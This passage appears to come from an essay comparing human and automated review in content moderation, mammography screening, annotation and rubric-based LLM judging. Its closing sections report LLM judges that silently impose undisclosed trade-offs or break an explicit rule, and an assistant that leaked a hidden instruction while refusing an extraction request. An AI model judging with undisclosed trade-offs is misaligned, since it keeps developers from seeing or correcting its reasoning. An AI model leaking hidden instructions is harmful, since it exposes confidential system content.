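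Dave Willner, who wrote Facebook's first long rulebook, has described a way to recover the warning that disagreement used to give. The platform rewrites its policy in several different wordings and has a model judge each post under all of them. If the verdicts differ, the post goes back to the people who write the policy. Suppose the model would remove a certain post under a share p of all possible wordings, and the platform tries k wordings chosen at random. The chance that the verdicts differ is

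1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

With five wordings, this gives:

| Share of wordings under which the model removes the post | Chance of referral to a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 67% |
| 95% | 23% |
| 100% | 0% |

The method catches most posts on which the model's verdict is unstable, and five readings by a model cost far less than one by a person. But it detects sensitivity to wording, which is only a proxy for whether people would dispute the verdict. A model that consistently applied a contestable definition of hate speech would give the same answer every time. Adding models from other developers would expose some of these cases, but not a rule that is clear and wrong. Under a strict ban on pictures of naked children, every model that followed the policy would remove the napalm photograph, whatever the wording, and no one at the platform would be alerted.

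## Medical second reads: are patients worse off when software replaces a reader?

Breast cancer screening offers unusually good evidence about what patients lose or gain when an automated check takes over an expert's work. Later diagnoses usually show whether a reading was right, whereas a moderator who removes a post or a maintainer who declines a feature rarely finds out. Radiologists also rely partly on tacit standards, since they can sense an abnormality in half a second without being able to locate it.

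### Double reading and interval cancers

Most European screening programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers examine every mammogram and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reader catches some cancers that the first missed, which raises sensitivity by 5% to 15%, according to *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence*.

If the readers disagree, further readers decide whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration. Some centres in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*). All this takes a lot of expert time, and Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs.

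A woman who is not recalled has no biopsy, so screening alone cannot show whether the readers missed a cancer. Researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one, often because the woman has noticed symptoms. These are the fairest test of what a reading missed, because they include cancers that every reader overlooked, human or software. Screening also detects some cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding more of these improves a reader's detection rate without helping anyone, but it does not reduce the number of interval cancers.

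Interval cancers are still a crude measure of how well mammograms are read, because most of them would occur even with a perfect reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted only 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram.

### Computer-aided detection

American radiologists adopted an earlier kind of software long before anyone knew whether it helped. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammography in 1998. The program marked suspicious spots, and a radiologist decided what to do about them. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* reports that fewer than 5% of radiologists used it at first, but adoption rose sharply once Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid more for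 readings that included it. By 2008, radiologists were using such programs for 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

In 2007 Fenton and others reported that radiologists who used the software between 1998 and 2002 read less accurately overall. A larger study in 2015 covered 271 radiologists and 323,973 women. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that study's sensitivity as 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and its specificity as 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. By then Medicare had paid extra for the software for more than ten years, apparently with no benefit to patients.

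Current systems learn what cancers look like from examples instead of following rules that people wrote, and they raise far fewer false alarms. Warren and colleagues cite a British study from 2005 in which the software of the time made an average of 1.59 false marks per woman. The Google system they tested made an average of 0.12 per healthy woman. A radiologist who has to dismiss false marks on nearly every normal case will probably stop taking the software's marks seriously.

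The newer systems also assess the whole examination, so a screening programme can use them as independent readers or to decide how many people should read each case.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

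In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score, then sent low-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, so a human still read every examination. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of examinations in this group went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

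| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

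The researchers decided beforehand to count AI-supported screening as no worse if they could be confident that its rate of interval cancers was less than 20% above that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met that standard. ecancer presents the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, which is too strong, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. A trial would need roughly 580,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

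The number of interval cancers is also a blunt measure of reading quality. If readers could have spotted 20% to 30% of the control group's 93 interval cancers, better reading could have prevented only about 19 to 28. Preventing 11 of those would be a considerable improvement, if the difference is real. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively.

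Sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points, and this difference was statistically significant. It needs some care, however, because of how the trial defines sensitivity:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The AI group's sensitivity was 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%. If it had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93) ≈ 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding 76 more cancers at screening, whether or not finding them prevented any interval cancers.

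If all 76 extra cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76 instead of 11. Most of the extra cancers would apparently have come to light later, or perhaps never. Earlier reports from the trial described them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, the sort that screening is meant to find. Some may still have been harmless. The next round of screening should help settle this, because if AI mainly found cancers early, later rounds should find fewer.

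MASAI also tested two changes together. Most women lost a second human reading, and their remaining radiologist gained an AI assistant. The trial shows that this exchange was safe in Sweden, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It cannot show how much removing the second reader alone would have harmed the women, or how much the AI's marks helped them.

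### An AI second reader in the NHS

Warren and colleagues tested a more direct replacement, using old mammograms from two NHS centres in London, so the study did not affect the women's care. The human arm kept the verdicts of each case's two original readers, while the AI arm replaced the second reader with Google's system. The researchers then had 22 NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration.

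The sample began with 50,000 women. The AI could not process 4,354, for reasons such as breast implants or an unusual number of images, and another 44 had inadequate records, which left 45,602. Warren and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months, which includes interval cancers and those found at the next screening. Sensitivity was low in both arms because many of these tumours would have been invisible or nearly so.

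| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity after arbitration | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Readings by people before arbitration | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Final accuracy was about the same in both arms. Sensitivity was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI arm, with an interval from −0.7 to 3.2. Even the low end of that interval is well within the 5-point loss the researchers had set as their limit.

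Arbitrations rose by 53%, however, and they take much longer than ordinary readings. The increase was 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall and 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as long as five readings, so the human arm needs 91,204 + 5 × 3,449 = 108,449 units of reading time and the AI arm needs 45,602 + 5 × 5,283 = 72,017. That is a saving of about 34%, which is large but smaller than the 50% cut in readings. Warren and colleagues put the saving at 40%. Their companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), used the same assumption at five NHS services and estimated a saving of 32%.

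### What arbitration removed

The similar final accuracy conceals a big difference before arbitration. Converting Warren and colleagues' percentages into numbers of women gives the following, where a reader "flags" a case by voting to recall:

| When doctors found the cancer | Two humans: either flagged it | Two humans: recalled after arbitration | Human and AI: either flagged it | Human and AI: recalled after arbitration |
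|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The human readers score 352 out of 352 in the first row by definition, because doctors could find a cancer at the original screening only if a reader had flagged it. The next two rows give a fairer comparison. A human and the AI together flagged 124 cancers that doctors did not find until later, against 51 for two humans. The AI could have led to earlier diagnosis for more patients, but arbitrators rejected most of these flags, leaving 31 for the human and AI and 21 for the two humans.

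Among the AI's own recalls, Warren and colleagues counted 93 correct ones that the arbitrators overruled. Doctors had found 13 of these women's cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next one.

But the arbitrators also prevented many unnecessary recalls. The AI wrongly flagged 3,124 women without cancer for recall, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 of those decisions, or 74%. Each of those women would otherwise have had unnecessary tests and probably an anxious wait. The arbitrators prevented about 25 false recalls for every correct recall they overruled. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary recalls an earlier diagnosis is worth, which the study does not specify. Someone who thinks it is worth 50 should want arbitrators to overrule the AI less often.

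Some of the 93 losses are also less clear-cut than they look. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of these women. In 36 cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators were right to reject what it showed them. Recalling these women might have found the cancer anyway, but only by luck. In 24 cases the AI marked only the cancer, and these are the arbitrators' clearest mistakes. In another 20 it marked the cancer along with other areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI found one of them.

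The human arm suggests that arbitrators don't apply a steady standard. They declined to recall 26 women with cancer whom the NHS had recalled at the time, although they saw the same images as their predecessors. This may be partly because no patient was waiting for the answer, but some of the difference is surely due to the inconsistency that Goldberg found in psychologists.

Readers may also treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review first readings by either a person or an AI, with the source hidden in half the cases. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the radiologist corrected it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Radiologists corrected 13.6% of errors when the source was hidden and 19.1% when it was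 disclosed. They also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI. Suspicion of the AI mostly helped in this test, because most of its errors were false alarms.

Such habits may not last. Only one of Warren and colleagues' 22 readers had used AI before. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots flagged by the AI at first, but only 12% by the second year. If arbitrators in breast screening changed in the same way, they would accept more of the AI's early detections and more of its false alarms. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or had just started deferring to it.

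### Cancers that only the second human found

Replacing a reader can harm some patients even if the total number of cancers found goes up. Kelly and colleagues looked for such cases among 115,973 women at five NHS services. In a simulation that stopped before arbitration, one human and the AI found 231 cancers that two humans missed, but missed 40 that two humans found. The remaining human reader was the same in both versions, so only the replaced reader had noticed those 40 cancers.

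Kelly and colleagues classed 35 of the 40 tumours as high risk, meaning they were either invasive or high-grade growths still confined to the milk ducts. But 215 of the other 231 were also high risk, so replacing the reader seems to benefit women as a group on balance. However, the gain of 231 is inflated, because Warren and colleagues' results suggest that arbitrators would reject many of those recalls.

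The benefit of a second reader depends less on that reader's own accuracy than on whether they find what the first one misses. If two readers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, then together they miss

m₁ × m₂.

If the same cancers are hard for both readers, the two will both miss more cancers than they would if their misses were unrelated. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), a German study, allows a rough test. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 15,356 women, and doctors confirmed 115 cancers. The average radiologist missed 23.5% of these and the AI missed 11.3%. If misses were unrelated, two radiologists would both miss 0.235 × 0.235 ≈ 5.5% of the cancers, and a radiologist and the AI would both miss 0.235 × 0.113 ≈ 2.7%. The actual figures were 8.7% and 3.5%.

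The AI was therefore a useful partner partly because it made different mistakes from the radiologists. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from 115 cancers, and that total leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed. In four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion, which may make two human readers' mistakes even more alike.

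Because software and radiologists make different mistakes, they also miss cancers in different patients. In the German study, the AI alone found ten cancers, and all nine of the invasive ones were of a relatively slow-growing type. It missed 13, including four of the 12 "triple-negative" cancers, an aggressive type. The average radiologist missed about two of the 12. Patients might be worse off overall if software missed a few more aggressive cancers, even if it found a larger number of slow-growing ones, but a difference of two cancers is far too small to establish that this happens.

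MASAI is somewhat reassuring because it used essentially the same software. If AI-supported screening regularly missed aggressive cancers, they should have turned up as interval cancers, but the AI group had fewer aggressive interval cancers than the control group. However, a radiologist also read every examination in that group and may have caught what the software missed.

Nobody has yet found a simple way to describe the cancers that AI misses. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, examined 26 cancers on which AI and people had disagreed. The cancers missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those missed by people. Lehnen and colleagues found nearly the reverse for small tumours. Their AI detected 92% of invasive cancers up to 1 cm, while the average radiologist detected 72%. The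 two studies used different software, and van Winkel and colleagues had very few cases. A hospital cannot assume that one system has the same weaknesses as another.

### Earlier images and clinical history

Human readers have context that many AI systems lack. A radiologist who sees a shadow can check whether it was there three years ago, and a shadow that has not changed is more likely to be harmless. The Google system uses only the four current images.

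At a woman's first screening, the human reader doesn't have the advantage of earlier images. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the AI recalled 7.1% of women at these examinations and the first human reader recalled 11.8%, while the AI found slightly more cancers (10.0 per 1,000 women against 9.2). Among women whom the NHS had screened before, the AI still found more cancers, but it also recalled more women than the human readers did. This pattern is consistent with earlier images helping people rule out false alarms, though women at their first screening also differ in other ways, such as being younger.

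In the AI arm of Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators said that earlier images changed their decision in 60% of the cases where they were available. But the images may also have misled them. Of the 93 cases in which arbitrators wrongly overruled the AI, 75% had earlier images, compared with about half of all the cases they arbitrated in that arm. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change since the last screening and concluded that nothing was wrong. This reasoning is usually sound, but it fails when a cancer grows slowly or was already visible last time.

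Doctors' notes are another kind of context. For example, a pale patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such notes with 227 radiologists and 324 patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions either from the X-ray alone or with the patient's history, an AI's predictions, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

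With patients' histories, the radiologists' estimates were on average 4.0% closer to the experts' verdict. Part of this small improvement may only reflect that the five experts had read the same histories. The AI had no histories, yet it matched the experts better than 78% of the radiologists did. The histories therefore helped somewhat, but for most radiologists they did not make up for reading the image less well than the AI.

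The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' estimates on average. They made the estimates better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was partly based on the same features of the image as their own opinion, so they counted some of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually give a case either to a person or to the AI, and seldom to a person who can see the AI's answer.

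That advice is hard to reconcile with MASAI, where radiologists saw the AI's marks and screening seems to have improved. The chest X-ray experiment used an academic AI system from 2019, and most of its radiologists read for remote services, so the results may not carry over to mammograms. Still, the experiment suggests that the arbitrators in Warren and colleagues' study may have rejected so many correct recalls partly because they underrated the AI.

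Developers can also give software much of this context. Privacy rules and the work of removing names made it hard to collect patient histories for training the chest X-ray system, and Warren and colleagues recommend adding earlier mammograms to theirs. Most of what the AI lacked in these studies was information that hospitals already hold, which is easier to supply than a standard that no radiologist can put into words.

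### Screening without a human reader

These studies make a good case for replacing one of two readers when people still arbitrate. In the NHS study, accuracy held up. In MASAI, one radiologist with AI support, instead of two radiologists, read most women's scans, and interval cancers did not increase by more than the permitted margin. A programme short of radiologists could reasonably make the change if it has enough arbitrators and keeps some second readers for cases the software cannot process.

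The case for removing the last human reader is much weaker, because every woman in MASAI had at least one human reader. Warren and colleagues kept the first human reader, and arbitrators decided the disputed cases. Without arbitration, the human reader and the AI would have recalled 11.8% of women without cancer instead of 3.2%.

The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to testing whether patients are worse off. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 0.93 to 1.04). But Lehnen and colleagues explain that the cases the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, where radiologists decided whom to recall, so "AI alone" means that software chose which images the radiologists discussed. Two radiologists also read every examination in the study, so a woman whose cancer the AI missed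 could still be recalled.

Software could recall fewer healthy women without human help if its threshold were raised, but it would then miss some cancers. Somebody also has to set the threshold, and Kelly and colleagues found that an old setting can fail badly. They chose theirs using mammograms from around 2016, then ran the system in the background at two London services from late 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. A newer model of mammography machine was probably one cause of the difference.

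The researchers noticed the problem in about two weeks because they could compare the software with the people reading the same images. Their rule was that the AI should recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader did. After they reset the threshold, one service's AI still recalled 10.0% of women, compared with 4.7% for the human reader.

A service with no human readers would lose that comparison. It would still notice a surge in recalls, and biopsies would soon show that most of them were false alarms. If the software began to miss cancers, the error would be much harder to see. Recalls would fall, and in a programme that screens every three years, the missed cancers could take that long to appear. The service would then need radiologists to find out what had gone wrong, but they might have lost some of their skill, as some doctors may have after they began using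 AI in colonoscopy.

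## Annotation: does a rubric determine the verdict?

Doctors can check a mammogram reading against later diagnoses, but no later event shows whether an AI model gave good travel advice, so developers compare their checks with people's opinions of the advice. In annotation, people label items, for example as hateful or harmless, or rank them, such as by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a check to reproduce these judgments or test it against them, so the judgments define what the check should do.

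Annotators usually work from guidelines or a rubric. If the rubric determined the verdict, it wouldn't matter who applied it, and nothing would be lost if an LLM judge replaced the annotators.

### Imposing a standard or recording opinions

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two purposes for annotation guidelines. Prescriptive guidelines set out one standard, which annotators apply whether or not they share it. A social media company needs such labels to train software that enforces its policy. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, so the labels work like an opinion survey. Many datasets follow neither approach explicitly, so nobody can tell whether a label records a policy or an opinion.

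To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 people to each set of instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
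| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, given detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. A vague term leaves annotators to use their own standards, as it did with Facebook's moderators. Detailed guidelines largely replaced those standards. The high kappa shows that the guidelines were clear, but not that they drew the line in the right place. Röttger and colleagues also accept that no guidelines cover every post, so annotators still have to use their own judgment on the rest.

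### Error or a difference of standards

Dataset builders traditionally assumed that each item had one correct label and treated disagreement as noise, which they removed by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the case against this. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that annotators often disagree because the item itself is ambiguous. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski then studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. "Perspectivist" researchers now want datasets to keep every annotator's label.

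Suppose 30% of people find a certain post hateful and 70% don't. A majority of five randomly chosen annotators will call it hateful about 16% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 2% of the time. Hiring more annotators therefore reduces error if the 30% are mistaken, but if they are the people the post insults, it makes the final label less likely to reflect their view.

Much of the disagreement does not seem to come from error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that individual annotators differ in consistent ways. Some readily label a text with several emotions where others choose one,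 and annotators also place the boundaries between similar emotions differently.

Consistent differences between annotators rule out the day-to-day noise that Goldberg found in psychologists. But an annotator who misunderstood the instructions would also differ consistently, so consistency doesn't prove that both annotators have a defensible standard. *NUTMEG* (2025) offers a statistical compromise that keeps disagreements between social groups and treats the remaining variation as noise. This preserves a minority's disagreement only if the researchers have recorded who belongs to that minority.

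Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines settles part of the dispute. If annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and somebody should find out which. Disagreement under descriptive guidelines may be what the researchers wanted to measure. Datasets of preferences between AI answers are the hard cases, because developers ask annotators for opinions and then train a single model on the result as if it were a policy.

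### Criteria drift

Even one person working alone may not have a fixed standard. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who built products with language models try to write checks for a model's output. The model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags. A tool suggested criteria to the participants, had them grade some outputs as good or bad, and chose the automatic checks that best matched their grades.

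The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began by rejecting any output containing a name that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided to accept those in which most of the names were proper nouns.

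Two participants interpreted the ban on hashtags differently. One did not want the model to extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while the other wanted Nike without the symbol. Both received the same check, which only looked for the symbol, so it matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. The first participant could state the stricter criterion only after grading several outputs.

The term "criteria drift" covers two kinds of change. Someone may discover a standard they already held but had never needed to state, as seems to have happened with the hashtags. Or they may lower a standard to suit what the model produces, as plausibly happened when the requirement changed from all names to most. The first kind improves a check and the second may make it worse, but both look the same in a log of revised criteria.

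Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would ever settle, because the criteria depend on which outputs people see. They compare this to how courts keep refining the law as new cases arrive. The comparison fits Hart's argument that lawmakers have no settled aim for cases they never imagined. But the participants worked for at most 40 minutes, so the study can't show whether their criteria would have settled after a week.

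### Later evidence on drift

In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), twelve practitioners used an LLM to help score items such as essays and job applications. They too found their criteria gradually by reading the results, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This repeats the earlier finding on new tasks, though the research team overlaps with the earlier one and each session was again short.

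Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, tried to measure what a rubric misses when its writer has seen no attempts at the task. In their invented example, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One attempt enters formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. A rubric that checks only the numbers gives both the same score, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as somebody edits a figure. Someone comparing the two attempts would easily notice the difference.

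On real spreadsheet tasks, rubrics that an AI model wrote from the request and the original file passed 42.6% of 312 wrong results, while Hasanbeig and colleagues' rubrics passed 29.5%. This gap is weak evidence that seeing attempts helps, because their system also had access to the differences between the correct spreadsheet and the original, and revising its rubrics after one attempt did not improve the grading. Comparing attempts by three different models helped somewhat. It led to revisions of 29 of the 259 rubrics, and coverage of the required corrections rose from 38.5% to 48.6% on the 27 tasks where Hasanbeig and colleagues compared it. AI reviewers audited 19 revisions and judged 11 better, 4 worse and 4 neutral. Some of the bad revisions showed the harmful form of drift, in which the rubric came to accept a mistake that all three models had made.

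*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is the largest test of whether standards change over time. In it, 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01). But the weights the researchers as a group gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not detectably change.

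Between the two rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned an LLM to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. Researchers rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's rating had risen by more than that, which cancelled out the apparent improvement. The title overstates the case for drift, since the average rise could be due to chance. The result looks more like Goldberg's, in which people apply a steady policy inconsistently. That is fairly good news for rubrics, because it suggests that a written record of a group's priorities stays accurate for at least a few weeks.

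### When a rubric picks no winner

A rubric with settled criteria can still leave the verdict open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A mentions walking and the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria but does not fix their weights, so both of these weightings are consistent with it:

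| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two ways to travel | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Recommends one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Under the first weighting A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and under the second B wins by the same margin, so people can agree on all eight marks and still disagree about which answer is better.

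To state when a rubric does determine a winner, let xₖ be A's mark minus B's on criterion k, and let wₖ be the weight of that criterion. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. A's lead is

L(w) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The rubric determines that A wins if L(w) is above zero for every weighting it permits, and that B wins if L(w) is below zero for every one. Otherwise it determines no winner, as is the case here, where L(w) ranges from −0.40 to +0.40. If a rubric requires only that every weight be positive, it determines that A wins only when A is at least as good as B on every criterion and better on at least one.

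Rubrics with fixed weights, such as those in *Xpertbench*, nearly always produce a winner. But whoever chose the weights has already made the trade-off between criteria, perhaps without thinking about the cases where it matters. Weighted scoring also lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so a rubric's writers have to state absolute requirements, such as FrontierCode's blockers, separately.

### How LLM judges handle conflicting criteria

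Pan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges can detect when a rubric doesn't determine a winner. Their benchmark has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as picking the larger of two numbers. Five pass-or-fail criteria cover correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. The criteria conflict in 1,345 of the pairs.

In the first test, the judges received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so they did not need to read the answers. They were told to return "underdetermined" if the criteria conflicted, and not to invent weights or count which answer won more criteria. Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, were correct on every pair where the criteria did not conflict, but they chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Pan and colleagues repeated the test with the answers in the opposite order, and in 577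 cases a model chose the same answer both times. All 577 choices followed the prohibited rule of picking the answer that won more criteria.

Reasoning almost eliminated this fault. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, and they still picked the right winner whenever there was one.

Judges that had to read the answers did less well. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 conflicting pairs from the benchmark, each in both orders. It never chose a winner when given the explicit rule. When the instructions left the trade-off open, it chose a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it mentioned no assumption about which criteria mattered more. Pan and colleagues call this "silent value completion".

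Choosing a winner when nobody has ruled it out isn't obviously wrong, and people do it whenever they give an overall judgment. The problem is that the judge doesn't disclose the trade-off, so a developer who sees only the verdict cannot tell that the judge has made one, or whether it will make the same one next time.

The explicit rule was also less effective on ordinary AI answers. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. All four people had agreed that the criteria conflicted on these pairs and in which directions. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, and three smaller reasoning models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. None of the models broke the rule, because they had scored the criteria differently from the people and their own scores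 showed no conflict.

### Replacing a rater's criterion scores

Pan and colleagues then removed the LLM to see whether the same thing happens between people. MultiPref's raters score answers on each criterion and also say which answer they prefer overall. The researchers applied the strict rule, under which the winner must be at least as good on every criterion, to each rater's own scores and compared the result with that rater's overall preference. The rule picked the wrong answer in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%).

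They then kept the rule and the rater's overall preference but replaced the rater's criterion scores with the average of the other three raters' scores. On the same 2,707 comparisons, the rule now picked the wrong answer 780 times, or 28.8%. Using a single other rater's scores produced a similar increase, so averaging was not the cause.

These comparisons include only cases where the rule produced a winner from each set of scores, so a missing trade-off rule cannot explain the jump. The raters disagreed about what the criteria meant or how well each answer met them. Two people can use the same rubric, agree on what matters most, and still reach opposite verdicts because one finds an answer more helpful than the other does.

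The 0.6% may also give too favorable a picture. A rater who already prefers A may give A higher marks on everything. The criterion scores would then partly restate the overall judgment instead of explaining it. The data can't distinguish this from careful scoring. If it is common, collecting scores on separate criteria recovers less of the reviewer's reasoning than it seems to.

### Reliability on single criteria

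Developers often divide a rubric into small yes-or-no criteria to leave less room for such differences. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that replacing broad principles with yes-or-no criteria for health advice raised a judge's agreement with clinicians from 0.29 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found no consistent gain from dividing up rubrics for essays and other tasks, partly because of how the separate scores were combined.

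The best LLM judges are about as accurate as people on clear criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduce RuVerBench, which contains 2,458 pairings of a piece of AI work with a single criterion. Human annotators decided whether the work met the criterion. The scores below average two rates, the share of met criteria that a judge recognises and the share of unmet ones:

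| Type of work | Best LLM judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 94.5 |
| Records of AI agents writing code | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) | 90.5 |

The judges date from the first half of 2026, so current models may well do better. The judges typically erred by accepting work that met only part of a criterion or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, a user asked an AI assistant to reveal a secret key. The assistant rightly refused but quoted a hidden instruction in its refusal. The judge detected the refusal but not the leak. Three leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, which suggests that a second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

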